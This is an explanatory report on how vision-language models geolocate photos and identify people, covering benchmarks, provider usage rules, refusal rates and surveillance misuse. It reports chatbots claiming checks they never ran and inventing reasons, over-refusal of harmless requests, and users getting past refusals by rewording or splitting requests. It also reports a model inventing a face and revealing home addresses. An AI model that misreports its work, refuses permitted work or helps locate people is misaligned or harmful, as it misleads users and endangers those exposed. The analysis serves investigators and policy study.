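|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
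| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

The median is the middle error, so Mythos Preview was more than 37 kilometres off on half the photos. Models with similar medians can still differ in how often they get very close. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median, but Kimi placed about 1.7 times as many photos within a kilometre.

The Flickr collection is public, so the models might have seen some of the photos in training. Anthropic also tested the models on a separate set of images from after their training cutoff and found a similar distribution of errors, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

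The comparison with people is much weaker. Anthropic did not have people attempt the same 6,000 photos. It took its human figures from Haas and colleagues, who reported median errors of 151 kilometres for GeoGuessr's Champion Division (the top 0.01% of players), 174 kilometres for the Master Division and 1,714 kilometres for the Gold Division. Anthropic's chart, *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, shows these medians as lines beside the models' errors, which makes two different experiments look like one. Anthropic does call the players a proxy and lists some of the differences.

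The players had an advantage because they could turn around and move along the street, while the models got a single still image. Other differences may have favoured the models. People often photograph something distinctive for Flickr, whereas a Street View scene may be an empty road.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on the type of photo. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. GPT-4.1 placed 61% of photos within one kilometre of their true location on a set made to resemble social media posts, where about 85% of the images contained some text. On street-level images from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 kilometres. These models are old now, but a model's accuracy on holiday pictures is still a poor guide to how well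 it will locate a video of a burnt-out village.

Accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Clubic's *90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position* reports that two free models had success rates of 87% and 91% when the security company McAfee tested them on more than 21,000 travel photos, but the models only had to name the city and country.

Beating GeoGuessr players does not show that a model can do an investigator's job. Players guess quickly from memory, with one minute per round in the championship finals, while an investigator may spend two days with satellite images. By 2023, PIGEON, a specialised model built by Haas and colleagues, had won all six of its matches against one of the world's best players, yet it placed only 40.4% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the correct location.

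Mao and colleagues compared people and models on the same places, and the people scored higher. They used 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr championship finals and let 23 models turn, zoom and move through the Street View scenes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. Under the scoring formula, those averages correspond to guesses about 207 and 70 kilometres from the true location.

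This comparison also gave each side different advantages. The players had a map to click on, while the models had to state coordinates without one, and only the better of two human guesses counted. But the models could take up to 40 steps. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which did best in Anthropic's test, were not among the 23 models. The evidence so far supports the claim that the best models rival very good GeoGuessr players on some kinds of photo, but not the broader claim that they are "superhuman".

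Another part of the same study helps to explain why models find the general area more easily than the exact spot. Mao and colleagues asked questions that required exploring the scene, such as finding a shop around the corner and reading its name. The best models answered only 35% of these correctly, and models that were good at naming places were not necessarily good at exploring. Large models can recognise a region from their extensive knowledge of soil, architecture and road markings, but finding where the camera stood requires carefully comparing one view with another.

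### How an early error spreads

News photos are a different problem because they have usually been published already. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten pictures by agency and newspaper photographers and asked whether each was real and where it came from. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, gave the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, getting all three right in just over a quarter of its answers. A fact-checker could have found the location, date and photographer fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

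Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for those words instead of the picture itself. The same description can fit many pictures. One ChatGPT model identified an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco as a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because both matched a description of a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling.

Chatbots in the test that got a photo's location wrong often got the date and photographer wrong too. One photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain, included someone in a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". Grok identified the Spanish-looking architecture and a car's number plate, but it gave more weight to the shirt and narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. Because the other clues pointed to Europe, it concluded that the photo showed floods in Italy. It then searched for the date and photographer of the wrong flood.

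If an answer depends on five inferences in a row, each right 90% of the time, and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Searching the web can make a mistake look better supported. For example, a model that wrongly places a flood photo in Venice can find plenty of real articles about floods there. In its test, 澎湃新闻 also found that searching could keep adding material in favour of a wrong candidate. An investigator who sees a long list of sources should ask whether they show that the photo was taken there or only that the place exists.

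Chatbots also described checks they had not made. When shown a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot claimed in a report to have extracted metadata, run three reverse image searches and analysed the shadows. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

Later models still make these errors. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began routinely asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about circulating claims. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, though this count doesn't give an error rate. Grok mistook footage of a fire in central Glasgow for an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, and gave a street, a date in 2024 and an Israeli news outlet that had supposedly posted the footage first. The Glasgow answers show that a precise address doesn't mean that a model has identified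 the place correctly.

### Using a model to get leads

An investigator should run a reverse image search before asking a model. The model is more useful if the search finds no copy of the image. The first prompt should leave out the place and date in the caption, because they can influence the answer. In the 2023 test, Bing already had the information that the photo came from Ottawa, and its answer listed the city's best-known landmark as visible in the photo.

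Investigators should ask the model for several possible locations, because a single answer hides the alternatives and encourages them to defend it. Bellingcat required one set of coordinates, but it did so to make its test harder. A useful prompt might be: "Suggest up to five places where this could have been taken. For each, list the details that point there and where they are in the picture. Then name something that should be visible if the place is right, and anything that counts against it. If there are too few clues, say so."

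The next step is to find each clue in the original image. Researchers at Georgia Tech (2026) had expert geolocators explain their answers in writing, then gave the same images to GPT-5, Gemini, Llama and other models. Even when a model named the right place, its explanation often included details that weren't in the image or left out small ones that were. A correct location with invented reasons can still be a good lead, but the reasons can't be used as evidence for it.

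The investigator should also disregard any check the model reports making, and do the check themselves if it matters. After the ten-photo test, ChatGPT wrote that it had not actually used Google Earth's 3D terrain to match a scene.

As in manual geolocation, the best of the remaining clues are fixed in place and fit only one candidate. Blurred writing deserves particular attention, because models can sometimes read signs that a person can't. In the Tow Center's test, most of the chatbots read the out-of-focus text in a photo of a protest in Los Angeles, which helped them find the exact location. Once a model has read a sign, a person can look for the same sign in street-level imagery.

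A second model is useful mainly when it disagrees with the first, because models learn from similar material and can make the same mistake, just as two face search tools can pick the same stranger. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 correctly placed a photo of a pub called the "Stags Head" in Cape Town, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both matched the name to a better-known pub in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, and Opus's final answer was Melbourne.

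Investigators also can't assume that a tool will correctly locate a photo that looks easy. The fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 rated their ten photos for difficulty before the test. They rated a Los Angeles street with a legible bus stop sign and a landmark building as the easiest, but Gemini placed it in Japan. The six tools did best on a photo that the fact-checkers had rated as moderately difficult.

Finally, the investigator tests each remaining candidate against satellite and street-level imagery, using the matching methods described earlier. For example, one of Bellingcat's 2025 test photos, taken in the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk, shows a hotel on the shore with a Ferris wheel just beyond the dunes. Most of the older models correctly placed it in the Netherlands, but many chose Scheveningen, another seaside town with a Ferris wheel.

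A vote among those models would have favoured the wrong town. An investigator who asked for several candidates and got both towns could rule out Scheveningen because its Ferris wheel stands on a pier. Noordwijk would pass that check, but Ferris wheels can be moved, so the investigator would still need to match the hotel and the line of the dunes before confirming the location.

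## What vision-language models refuse and what their providers' rules say

A model may readily suggest where someone filmed a video but decline to say who is in it, even when the person is a head of state. Providers have restricted the use of faces since they first let their models process pictures, but they restrict geolocation much less. Their written rules explain only part of this behavior, because models also refuse some requests that no rule mentions.

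### How models came to refuse faces

Blind people were the first to run into these restrictions. In March 2023 OpenAI and Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with poor sight, began testing an app that described users' photos. The app ran on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the model, the trial grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000 by September. Testers kept asking what they and the people they met looked like.

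The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reports that during the trial, OpenAI began blurring faces before the model processed the pictures. This kept the model from recognising anyone, but also from giving the testers the descriptions they wanted.

For the general release in September 2023, OpenAI trained the model to refuse. In this kind of training, people judge sample answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer a refusal whenever someone asks who is in a photo, the model learns to refuse. The training doesn't necessarily remove its ability to recognize the face, so a refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't have answered.

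GPT-4V refused to name a person in a photo or to judge whether two photos showed the same person. OpenAI therefore treated a one-to-one comparison like a search, so an investigator who already had a possible match would have got no help. OpenAI admitted that its refusals were broad and imperfect. It left open whether a model should name public figures, with Alan Turing as its example, and whether blind users should get special consideration.

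Google and Microsoft were cautious too. Google's chatbot Bard, which later became Gemini, refused to discuss pictures of people and deleted them. Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred people's faces, but The Decoder found that it then suggested other ways to find the person, such as Google Images or social media.

### OpenAI's refusal tests

OpenAI tested GPT-4V on photos of celebrities, members of Congress, and its own employees, who stood in for private people. The model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and OpenAI reports that it reduced the model's accuracy on such requests to 0%.

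The second figure is less informative than it looks. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so a model guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. If the model answered only 2% of requests and guessed each time, its overall accuracy would be

0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4%

which rounds to zero. Even if every one of those answers were right, accuracy would be only 2%. The score mainly reflects how often the model refused, and it doesn't show how many of the faces the model could have recognised.

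OpenAI (2025) published a system card in April 2025 for two later models, o3 and o4-mini, which it had also trained to refuse. This time it tested ordinary requests separately from adversarial ones, which are designed to defeat a refusal. OpenAI gave these scores, shown here as percentages:

| Model | Ordinary requests to name a person | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (older model) | 100% refused | 77% refused |
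| o4-mini | 100% refused | 88% refused |
| o3 | 100% refused | 95% refused |

All three models would have refused a reporter who asked plainly for a name. Someone trying to get around the refusal would have succeeded in nearly a quarter of attempts with o1 and in one out of twenty with o3. Although o3 resisted these attempts better than o1, both models refused plain requests more reliably. The scores don't show how often the names were right when a model did give one.

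Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI measured over-refusal by checking whether the models answered harmless questions on safety-related topics. o3 answered 84% of them and o4-mini 81%. The results for naming people include no such check, so a model that won't name a president from an official portrait looks just as successful as one that won't name a stranger on a train.

The restriction on identifying faces did not cover geolocation. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o4-mini refused every ordinary request to name a person, and in June a version of the model did best in Bellingcat's test of locating holiday photos.

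OpenAI's more recent results are less specific. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as its predecessors on tests that combine images with text to make a forbidden request. An investigator can't infer from this how often GPT-5.5 will decline to name someone.

### The written rules

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) and what customers may do with them in a separate document. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then requests from users. A newsroom that builds its own verification tool can change many of the model's defaults, but it can't switch off a rule at either of the top two levels. One fixed principle is that nobody should use the models for persecution or mass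 surveillance. OpenAI concedes that the models it has released don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, contains the rules for customers. The table compares them with Anthropic's *Usage Policy* as it stood in late November 2026. It also includes Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March, which covers agents (models that carry out tasks by operating websites and other software).

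| Act | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a person from a face | No clause on a single photo. Bans face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and live biometric identification in public places. | Bans tracking people without their consent, and counts facial recognition as a form of it. Agents may not use face recognition software or websites. |
| Naming a person from context, such as a caption | No specific clause. A general ban on compromising other people's privacy applies. | No clause on captions. Bans unmasking anonymous or pseudonymous people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. |
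| Locating a photo | No specific clause. The general privacy ban applies. | No clause on photos. Bans tracking a person's location without consent, and locating anonymous people in order to harm them. |
| Compiling a profile | Bans gathering private or sensitive information about people, or profiling them with it, without their authorisation. | Bans dossiers meant to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm. Agents may not build profiles based on sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. |

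OpenAI has trained models to decline when a user asks ChatGPT to name the man in a photo, though the request doesn't clearly break any specific OpenAI rule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, including trouble with rotated text and chess positions, but none of them concerns naming people.

According to the FAQ, ChatGPT doesn't process an image's metadata, the information stored with the picture that sometimes includes GPS coordinates. An investigator who has the original file should check the metadata herself, because the model may try to infer the location from roofs and road signs when the file already contains it.

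In 2023, OpenAI warned in the GPT-4V system card that the model could reveal the whereabouts of people who didn't want to be found. It thought the risk was limited because the model usually couldn't locate a photo more precisely than the city. That reassurance is out of date, since the best model in Anthropic's 2026 test placed almost a quarter of photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. Neither company's usage policy has a specific clause on locating images.

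### Applying the rules to real investigations

Locating the Minab video would be easy to defend under both sets of rules, because it meant finding a building site and didn't track anyone. Finding the street where a man's former wife now lives would break Anthropic's ban on tracking people without consent, and OpenAI prohibits harassment and attempts to compromise someone's privacy. The rules clearly distinguish these cases, but the model has to apply them to a picture and a sentence, which may not show who lives on the street.

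If Michael Colborne had asked a Claude agent to put Daniela Klette's wanted photo into PimEyes, he would have broken Anthropic's guidance, which makes no exception for fugitives or journalists. He could still have run the search himself and asked Claude to help with clues that didn't involve her face, such as the capoeira group.

The Tadamon investigation is harder to judge. Üngör and Shahhoud built a profile of Amjad Yousef, partly from Facebook. He had posted some of the details for his friends to see, but he hadn't authorised anyone to compile a profile. OpenAI's rule may forbid this, depending on whether posts like these count as "private or sensitive information". Under Anthropic's rule, the answer depends on what the profile is for. Exposing a killer harms him in the ordinary sense, and watching his page for months looks a lot like surveillance. Anthropic exempts journalism, with conditions,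 but a sensible reading of the rule would also allow for genocide scholars.

People who document war crimes for prosecutors may also be subject to providers' rules on law enforcement. Anthropic bans using its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest, though it permits legal research and analysis by courts and law enforcement agencies. OpenAI requires advance approval for any law enforcement purpose. Neither policy makes clear whether a non-profit that prepares files for an international court is doing law enforcement. Such a group should ask the provider before building its archive around a model.

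An investigator who gets a refusal hasn't necessarily broken a rule, and Anthropic says so about its automatic blocks. But both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid deliberate attempts to get round their safeguards, and either can close an account for it. OpenAI lets users appeal. It also bans "unsolicited safety testing", which might cover a reporter who uploads photos of strangers to see whether ChatGPT will name them. If OpenAI enforced the clause that way, the public would have to rely mostly on the company's own figures.

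### How the models behave in practice

Independent tests show that models differ in whom they will name. In mid-2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would not name Barack Obama in a photo from his 2008 campaign. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL all named him. None of the six named a man who was not famous, although his picture was easy to find online.

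Mistral's model replied that it couldn't identify people in images, which was untrue, since it had just identified Obama. A model's explanation for a refusal may be no more reliable than its other answers. The model also mistook Priscilla Chan, photographed with her husband Mark Zuckerberg, for his former colleague Sheryl Sandberg. These results come from a handful of photos, so they show how far models can differ but not how often each one refuses.

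Indicator ran more than 100 tests on seven AI tools in August 2025, after one of its reporters had trouble identifying the real people in TikTok videos that seemed to be deepfakes. Google's visual search tool, Lens, often showed a notice that results for people were limited. AI Mode, a chatbot-like feature of Google Search, answered more often but made more mistakes. It misidentified Jorge Ramos, a former anchor at the Spanish-language network Univision, as CNN's Anderson Cooper, who looks nothing like him.

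Two years earlier, Google's products had behaved the other way round. The Decoder found that Lens correctly identified OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while Bard wouldn't discuss pictures of people. Because tools from the same provider can follow different rules, investigators have to check each product, and check again after an update. All the models in the 2025 comparison now have successors, which may behave differently.

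Refusing to use a face does not always prevent a model from identifying someone from context.

Providers also have much less control over open-weight models, such as Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 2.5-VL, than over models they host. A provider can train an open-weight model to refuse and attach conditions to its licence, but it can't see what people ask a downloaded copy or suspend the account of someone who misuses it. Hosted models don't always refuse either. In January 2026 Grok, which runs on its provider's servers, invented a face for the masked ICE agent in Minneapolis when users asked for one.

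### Privacy, law, error and bias

Providers have given several reasons for refusing to name people, and each supports a different set of refusals.

Privacy matters most for people who aren't famous, whom models are also least able to name from a face. The Decoder considered GPT-4 far less capable of identifying them than the face search services PimEyes and Clearview AI. Refusing to name Obama therefore does little for anyone's privacy. A stranger on a train has been protected mainly by the model's inability to recognize them, and that protection would weaken if a provider connected its model to a face search engine or trained it on many more captioned photos of ordinary people.

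The legal reason depends less on who is in the picture. In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI mentions laws on facial privacy but doesn't name any. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and it lets people sue companies that don't. It isn't obvious how such a law applies to a model that keeps no separate record of each face. A cautious company may refuse to identify people anyway, because a user's good motives wouldn't necessarily protect the company in court.

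Legal risk also seems to have shaped OpenAI's usage policies. The bans on live biometric identification in public and on inferring emotions at work or school closely resemble prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's ban on live identification is wider because it applies to every user, while the EU's applies only to law enforcement. Rules based on these prohibitions work well for excluding a city-wide camera network, but they were not written for a researcher trying to identify a soldier from one photo.

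The risk of error is a stronger reason for refusing to name people. According to The Decoder, Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that a model might correctly recognise someone as a company's chief executive but give the wrong name. Models make similar mistakes about places, sometimes by a whole continent, and providers still let them answer. The difference is defensible because a wrong name usually does more harm than a wrong location, as the two Steve Groves found. But a blanket refusal treats all questions about identity alike, even though a wrong name is much more dangerous when the question is who fired the gun than when it is which senator is at the lectern.

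OpenAI also worried about bias, citing research showing that face recognition systems perform unequally across racial groups. It trained GPT-4V to refuse most questions about a person's race or age. Refusing everyone prevents a model from misnaming one group more often than another, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to measure whether the model still performs unequally. Before a provider relaxes its refusals, even for a small group of investigators, it should publish the error rates for different groups.

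## Judging whether refusals hinder accountability work

Whether a refusal hinders an investigator depends on what they could have found without the model. If a reverse image search gives them the answer, the refusal may delay them by only ten minutes. The harm is serious when no other tool supplies the answer before the deadline. Refusing a stalker likewise protects his victim only if he then fails to find her, or takes long enough for her to take precautions.

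Deadlines vary. A newsroom that locates a missile strike three weeks late has probably missed its chance to challenge the first official account, while an archive preparing material for prosecutors can often wait.

### Locating a photo

Investigators who ask a leading model to locate a photo now usually get an answer. In Bellingcat's October 2026 test, Postma and Ramalho note only five outright refusals, four from GeoSeer and one from Mistral's model. GeoSeer called the images unsuitable for geolocation, and Mistral's model said its image contained too little information. Neither mentioned privacy, though a model's stated reason for refusing isn't always the real one. The test shows that the models that answered all 52 photos don't generally refuse to locate such photos, but each might still refuse up to about 6% of similar ones (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

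Photos of people and their homes are a more sensitive test. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 iPhone photos in six Californian cities to imitate what people post on social media. Some showed an identifiable person in a public place, some a home, and some both. The researchers posed for many of them and deliberately left house numbers and number plates in view. They also photographed reflections in glass and car bodies, because a stalker had worked out the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka's address from reflections in her eyes.

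The researchers asked 13 models "Where is it?" and required an address in a fixed format. They also gave the task to 268 people recruited online, who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of geolocation. The table shows some results from when each model gave a single address. The last column counts unanswered photos as misses.

| | Gave an address | Median error of those answers | Within 564 metres |
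|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 30.0 km | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 9.6 km | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

Some of the missing answers were probably refusals on privacy grounds, but others may have resulted from caution. GPT-4o's few answers were very accurate, which suggests it gave an address mainly when the picture contained an obvious clue. An answer in the wrong format also counted as missing.

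Whether a model answers seems to depend a lot on how the request is worded. When Grainge and colleagues asked for a "speculative guess" about photos from four other collections, Claude Sonnet 4 apparently always answered. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4 in its reasoning mode answered 16% of the time when it had to give one address, and 41% when it could give three.

Luo and colleagues also told some models to work through the visual clues before answering. When allowed three guesses, GPT-4o then gave addresses for 94% of the photos it had previously left unanswered, Claude Sonnet 4 for 92% and Claude Opus 4 for 68%. But GPT-4o came within 564 metres on about 12% of those photos, and the two Claude models on about 2%. An investigator who rephrased the question in 2025 could usually get an answer, but it was seldom close enough to be useful. The missing answers therefore hindered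 investigators less than the low response rates suggest.

Investigators had a clearer loss, unrelated to refusals, when OpenAI withdrew o4-mini-high in August 2025. After complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, but Bellingcat reported that the best models for geolocation remained unavailable. In one test, o4-mini-high had correctly identified the street in a city photo, while GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country. Bellingcat also tried five of the hardest photos on GPT-5 Pro, which cost €200 a month, and found it no more accurate than the withdrawn model.

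Google's AI Mode did better than any of them, but Google offered it only in India, the United Kingdom and the United States, so reporters elsewhere couldn't simply switch to it. Most of those reporters probably lost only time, since Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, whom Willison quotes, had described the models as doing the same job faster.

### What the same help gives a stalker

Luo and colleagues chose 564 metres (1,850 feet) because Californian privacy law treats location data at least that precise as sensitive personal information. GPT-5 got that close nearly three times as often as the untrained people. Out of every 100 photos, it located about 11 more than they did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro located about 14 more than they did. A model that answers geolocation requests would considerably help a stalker who knows nothing about geolocation.

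The experiment may also understate the danger because it assumes an attacker who has nothing but one picture. A former partner may already know the town and the make of the car, and may have dozens of photos. If each photo gave an independent 17.4% chance of a close guess, ten would give about an 85% chance of at least one. Real guesses about the same street aren't independent, and he wouldn't know which was right, but if several agreed, he would know where to look.

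However, a guess within 564 metres still leaves about one square kilometre to search. The models also did worst on the most sensitive photos. When they gave one address, their average hit rate was about 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes than for photos of people in public places, and it fell by nearly three more points when the photo showed both a person and a home. They placed only 3.5% of the reflection photos within the radius. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may well do better.

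The available defences worked poorly. Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for screening unsafe content, consistently classified the photos as safe. Blurring revealing details left other clues for the models to use. Instructions to protect privacy made models refuse harmless questions while still answering risky ones. A provider that adopted those instructions would have denied investigators help without reliably stopping stalkers.

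Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, published in February 2026, considers harms beyond stalking by individuals. The UK AI Security Institute funded the project, which draws on Grainge and colleagues' accuracy tests. Privacy International warns of covert surveillance and discriminatory policing, and argues that location inference may discourage people from speaking or assembling freely. For example, a student who thinks the police can locate her from a friend's photo may stay away from a protest, even if the model would have guessed the wrong city.

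Privacy International acknowledges that investigative journalism may benefit from these models, but it focuses on the risks. Its evidence supports asking providers to assess and reduce those risks, but doesn't show that a refusal would prevent more harm than it caused, because that also requires measuring what investigators would lose.

### Naming a person

Models refuse to name people much more often than they refuse to locate photos, so refusals are most likely to hinder investigators when they need to identify someone. Indicator's comparison of seven tools began with one reporter's difficulty naming people, but it doesn't measure how much time investigators lose or how many findings they miss when a model refuses.

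Some well-documented cases allow a rough check of how much refusals hinder this work. Reporters identified Jonathan Ross, the ICE agent in Minneapolis, from politicians' public remarks and a court filing. A model could have helped find the filing without analyzing his face. In Daniela Klette's case, a chatbot's refusal would have delayed Michael Colborne by little more than the time it took to open PimEyes. Refusing to name a head of state is even less of a hindrance when a reverse image search finds a captioned copy.

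The Tadamon investigation is the best candidate for a case where a refusal would have hindered accountability work. Üngör and Shahhoud spent months looking through the pages of Syrian military units before they recognised the gunman, Amjad Yousef. A model that only named faces would probably not have helped, because he was not famous. But a model that compared his face with every photo on those pages might have cut the search from months to days. A refusal to compare faces, like GPT-4V's, would have blocked the part of the job that software could do best.

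Even there, the refusal would have decided the outcome only if a general model compared faces well and no specialised program was available. Tristan Lee's team had such a program for the Epstein files and still had to check matches by eye. A chatbot willing to name people would not have removed that step.

### What the alternatives cost

The alternatives have different weaknesses, and a newsroom can't always replace one with another.

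| Alternative | Cost | Legal risk | Who sees the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search engine | Often a paid subscription | High in some countries | The search company | Good for people with many photos online, weaker for others |
| Reverse image search | Usually free | Usually low | The search company | Good if the web already has a copy, poor for new images |
| Open-weight model on the investigator's computer | Hardware and technical skill | Depends on the task, the licence and local law | Nobody else | Behind the best hosted models on location |
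| Search by hand | Days to months | Higher if it involves deception | Only people the investigator shows it to | Can be very good with independent evidence |

Face search is the closest replacement for a model that names people and is far better at finding someone who isn't famous. However, European Union data-protection law generally restricts using biometric data to identify people, and exemptions for journalism differ between member states. A human-rights group may not have the same exemption as a newspaper. Uploading a witness's face also carries the privacy risk described earlier.

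An open-weight model keeps the picture private if it runs on the investigator's own machine, but not if the investigator uses it through a website. Open-weight models are less accurate than the best closed ones, though the gap may be narrowing. In the 2025 tests by Grainge and colleagues, the best open-weight model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, placed 36% of photos resembling social media posts within a kilometre, about 60% as many as the best closed model. In Anthropic's 2026 test, the open-weight Kimi K3 placed about 70% as many photos as Mythos Preview. The tests used different photos, so they can't establish a trend, but investigators with suitable hardware have a serious alternative for finding locations.

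Refusals probably hinder the least-equipped investigators most. Reporters on three-person local papers and most volunteers don't have a large newsroom's money for subscriptions, lawyers to ask about them, or trained staff to assign for two days. They also have the least time to write about the findings they missed.

When models don't refuse, the people they expose may have no practical defence. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test in which the technology site Futurism gave Grok people's names and asked for their addresses. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who weren't public figures. The test involved no photos, but it shows why identifying a stranger from a photo is dangerous. If a man learns the name of a woman he photographed on a train, he may then be able to get her home address.

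### Surveillance in Mali, China and Iran

State surveillance can harm far more people than stalking can. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. The company selected notable cases from those it detected, so the report can't show how common such misuse is, but it gives unusual detail about what the operators wanted from a model.

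In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards and check people against the national biometric registry. The operator had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number.

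An operator in China who spoke no Arabic used Claude to draft and translate messages to recruit informants among Uyghur fighters' contacts in Syria. The operator also used it to profile people under financial stress, find Uyghur businesses and locate specific individuals. Another group, linked to local security organs, asked for the meeting point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A third group compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures.

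Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units in Iran. One unit, part of an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other used Claude to build a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested identities from social networks.

These operations mainly used Claude to write software, sort text and prepare dossiers, and none depended on it to identify people from their faces. A separate Iran-linked operator compiled a list of US military personnel from photographs, but took the names from public captions. Refusing to identify faces would have stopped very little of this. That may be partly because the refusal already deters such requests, but a government that holds its citizens' identity photos also has little need for a chatbot to guess who they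 are.

The refusals Anthropic describes worked best against people who stated their aims openly. Claude declined to write a weekly "stability maintenance" report for one Chinese user, who reworded the request and got advice on suppressing ten named private citizens. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who had more success after splitting the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. An honest reporter will usually ask directly and give up when refused, so imperfect refusals can obstruct the reporter more reliably than a police officer who rewords the request.

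Account bans were more disruptive, but they didn't always end the work either. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says some operators moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards became too much trouble. In Mali, the system stayed in use because it ran on local models. Klein also thinks AI has made surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Lower costs still matter, because an office that can afford to investigate only 100 people a month has to leave many others alone.

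### If everyone can use something else

If a determined person can always use another tool, as these examples seem to suggest, then refusals protect no one, but they also barely hinder investigators, who can use the other tool too. A critic can claim that refusals both fail to protect people and ruin investigations only if stalkers and security services have better substitutes than investigators do.

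Sometimes they do. A state has police files and phone records that no newspaper can see. A stalker, however, often has less skill than an investigator and no colleagues to check his work. For each kind of user, a refusal matters by

effect of refusal = success rate with the model − success rate with the best substitute

Suppose a trained investigator with two days and satellite images can locate 70 out of 100 photos without a model and 75 with one. If the model refuses, the investigator locates five fewer photos. Suppose also that a model raises an untrained stalker's success rate from 6% to 17%, as the figures from Luo and colleagues loosely suggest. A refusal then stops the stalker from locating 11 out of 100 photos. The investigator's figures are invented, and the stalker's are only a rough guide because Luo and colleagues compared people working alone with models working alone.

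How many requests come from each group also matters. If investigators sent 1,000 such requests for every one from a stalker, refusing them all would, on average, stop investigators from finding 50 locations and stalkers from finding about 0.1. Helping a stalker find a woman in hiding may be much worse than losing a lead that somebody recovers the next day, but it would have to be hundreds of times worse to justify refusing every request on these numbers. Only providers can estimate the real mix, and most people who ask where a photo was taken are probably neither investigators nor stalkers.

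On present evidence, a blanket refusal to locate photos would be a mistake. There is much less reason to object when a model refuses to name strangers, since face search engines do that job better and a wrong or misused name can do great harm. Investigators are most likely to lose something important when a model refuses to compare a face with a short list of candidates, but nobody can reliably measure that loss yet.

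### An experiment that would measure the cost

Researchers could measure how much refusals hinder investigators by giving them matched tasks with and without a model. Each pair would contain two photos of similar difficulty, such as two street corners in the same region with equally legible signs. The organisers would know where each photo was taken and keep the photos offline. Investigators from large newsrooms, small papers and human-rights groups would work to a fixed deadline with all their usual tools, and the organisers would randomly choose which photo in each pair they worked on with a model's help.

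The experiment would need three conditions: no model, a model with its normal refusals, and the same model without them. Comparing the first two would show how much the model helps with its refusals in place, and comparing the last two would show how much the refusals hinder the work. A provider would have to supply the unrestricted version, because outsiders who bypassed the safeguards could lose their accounts.

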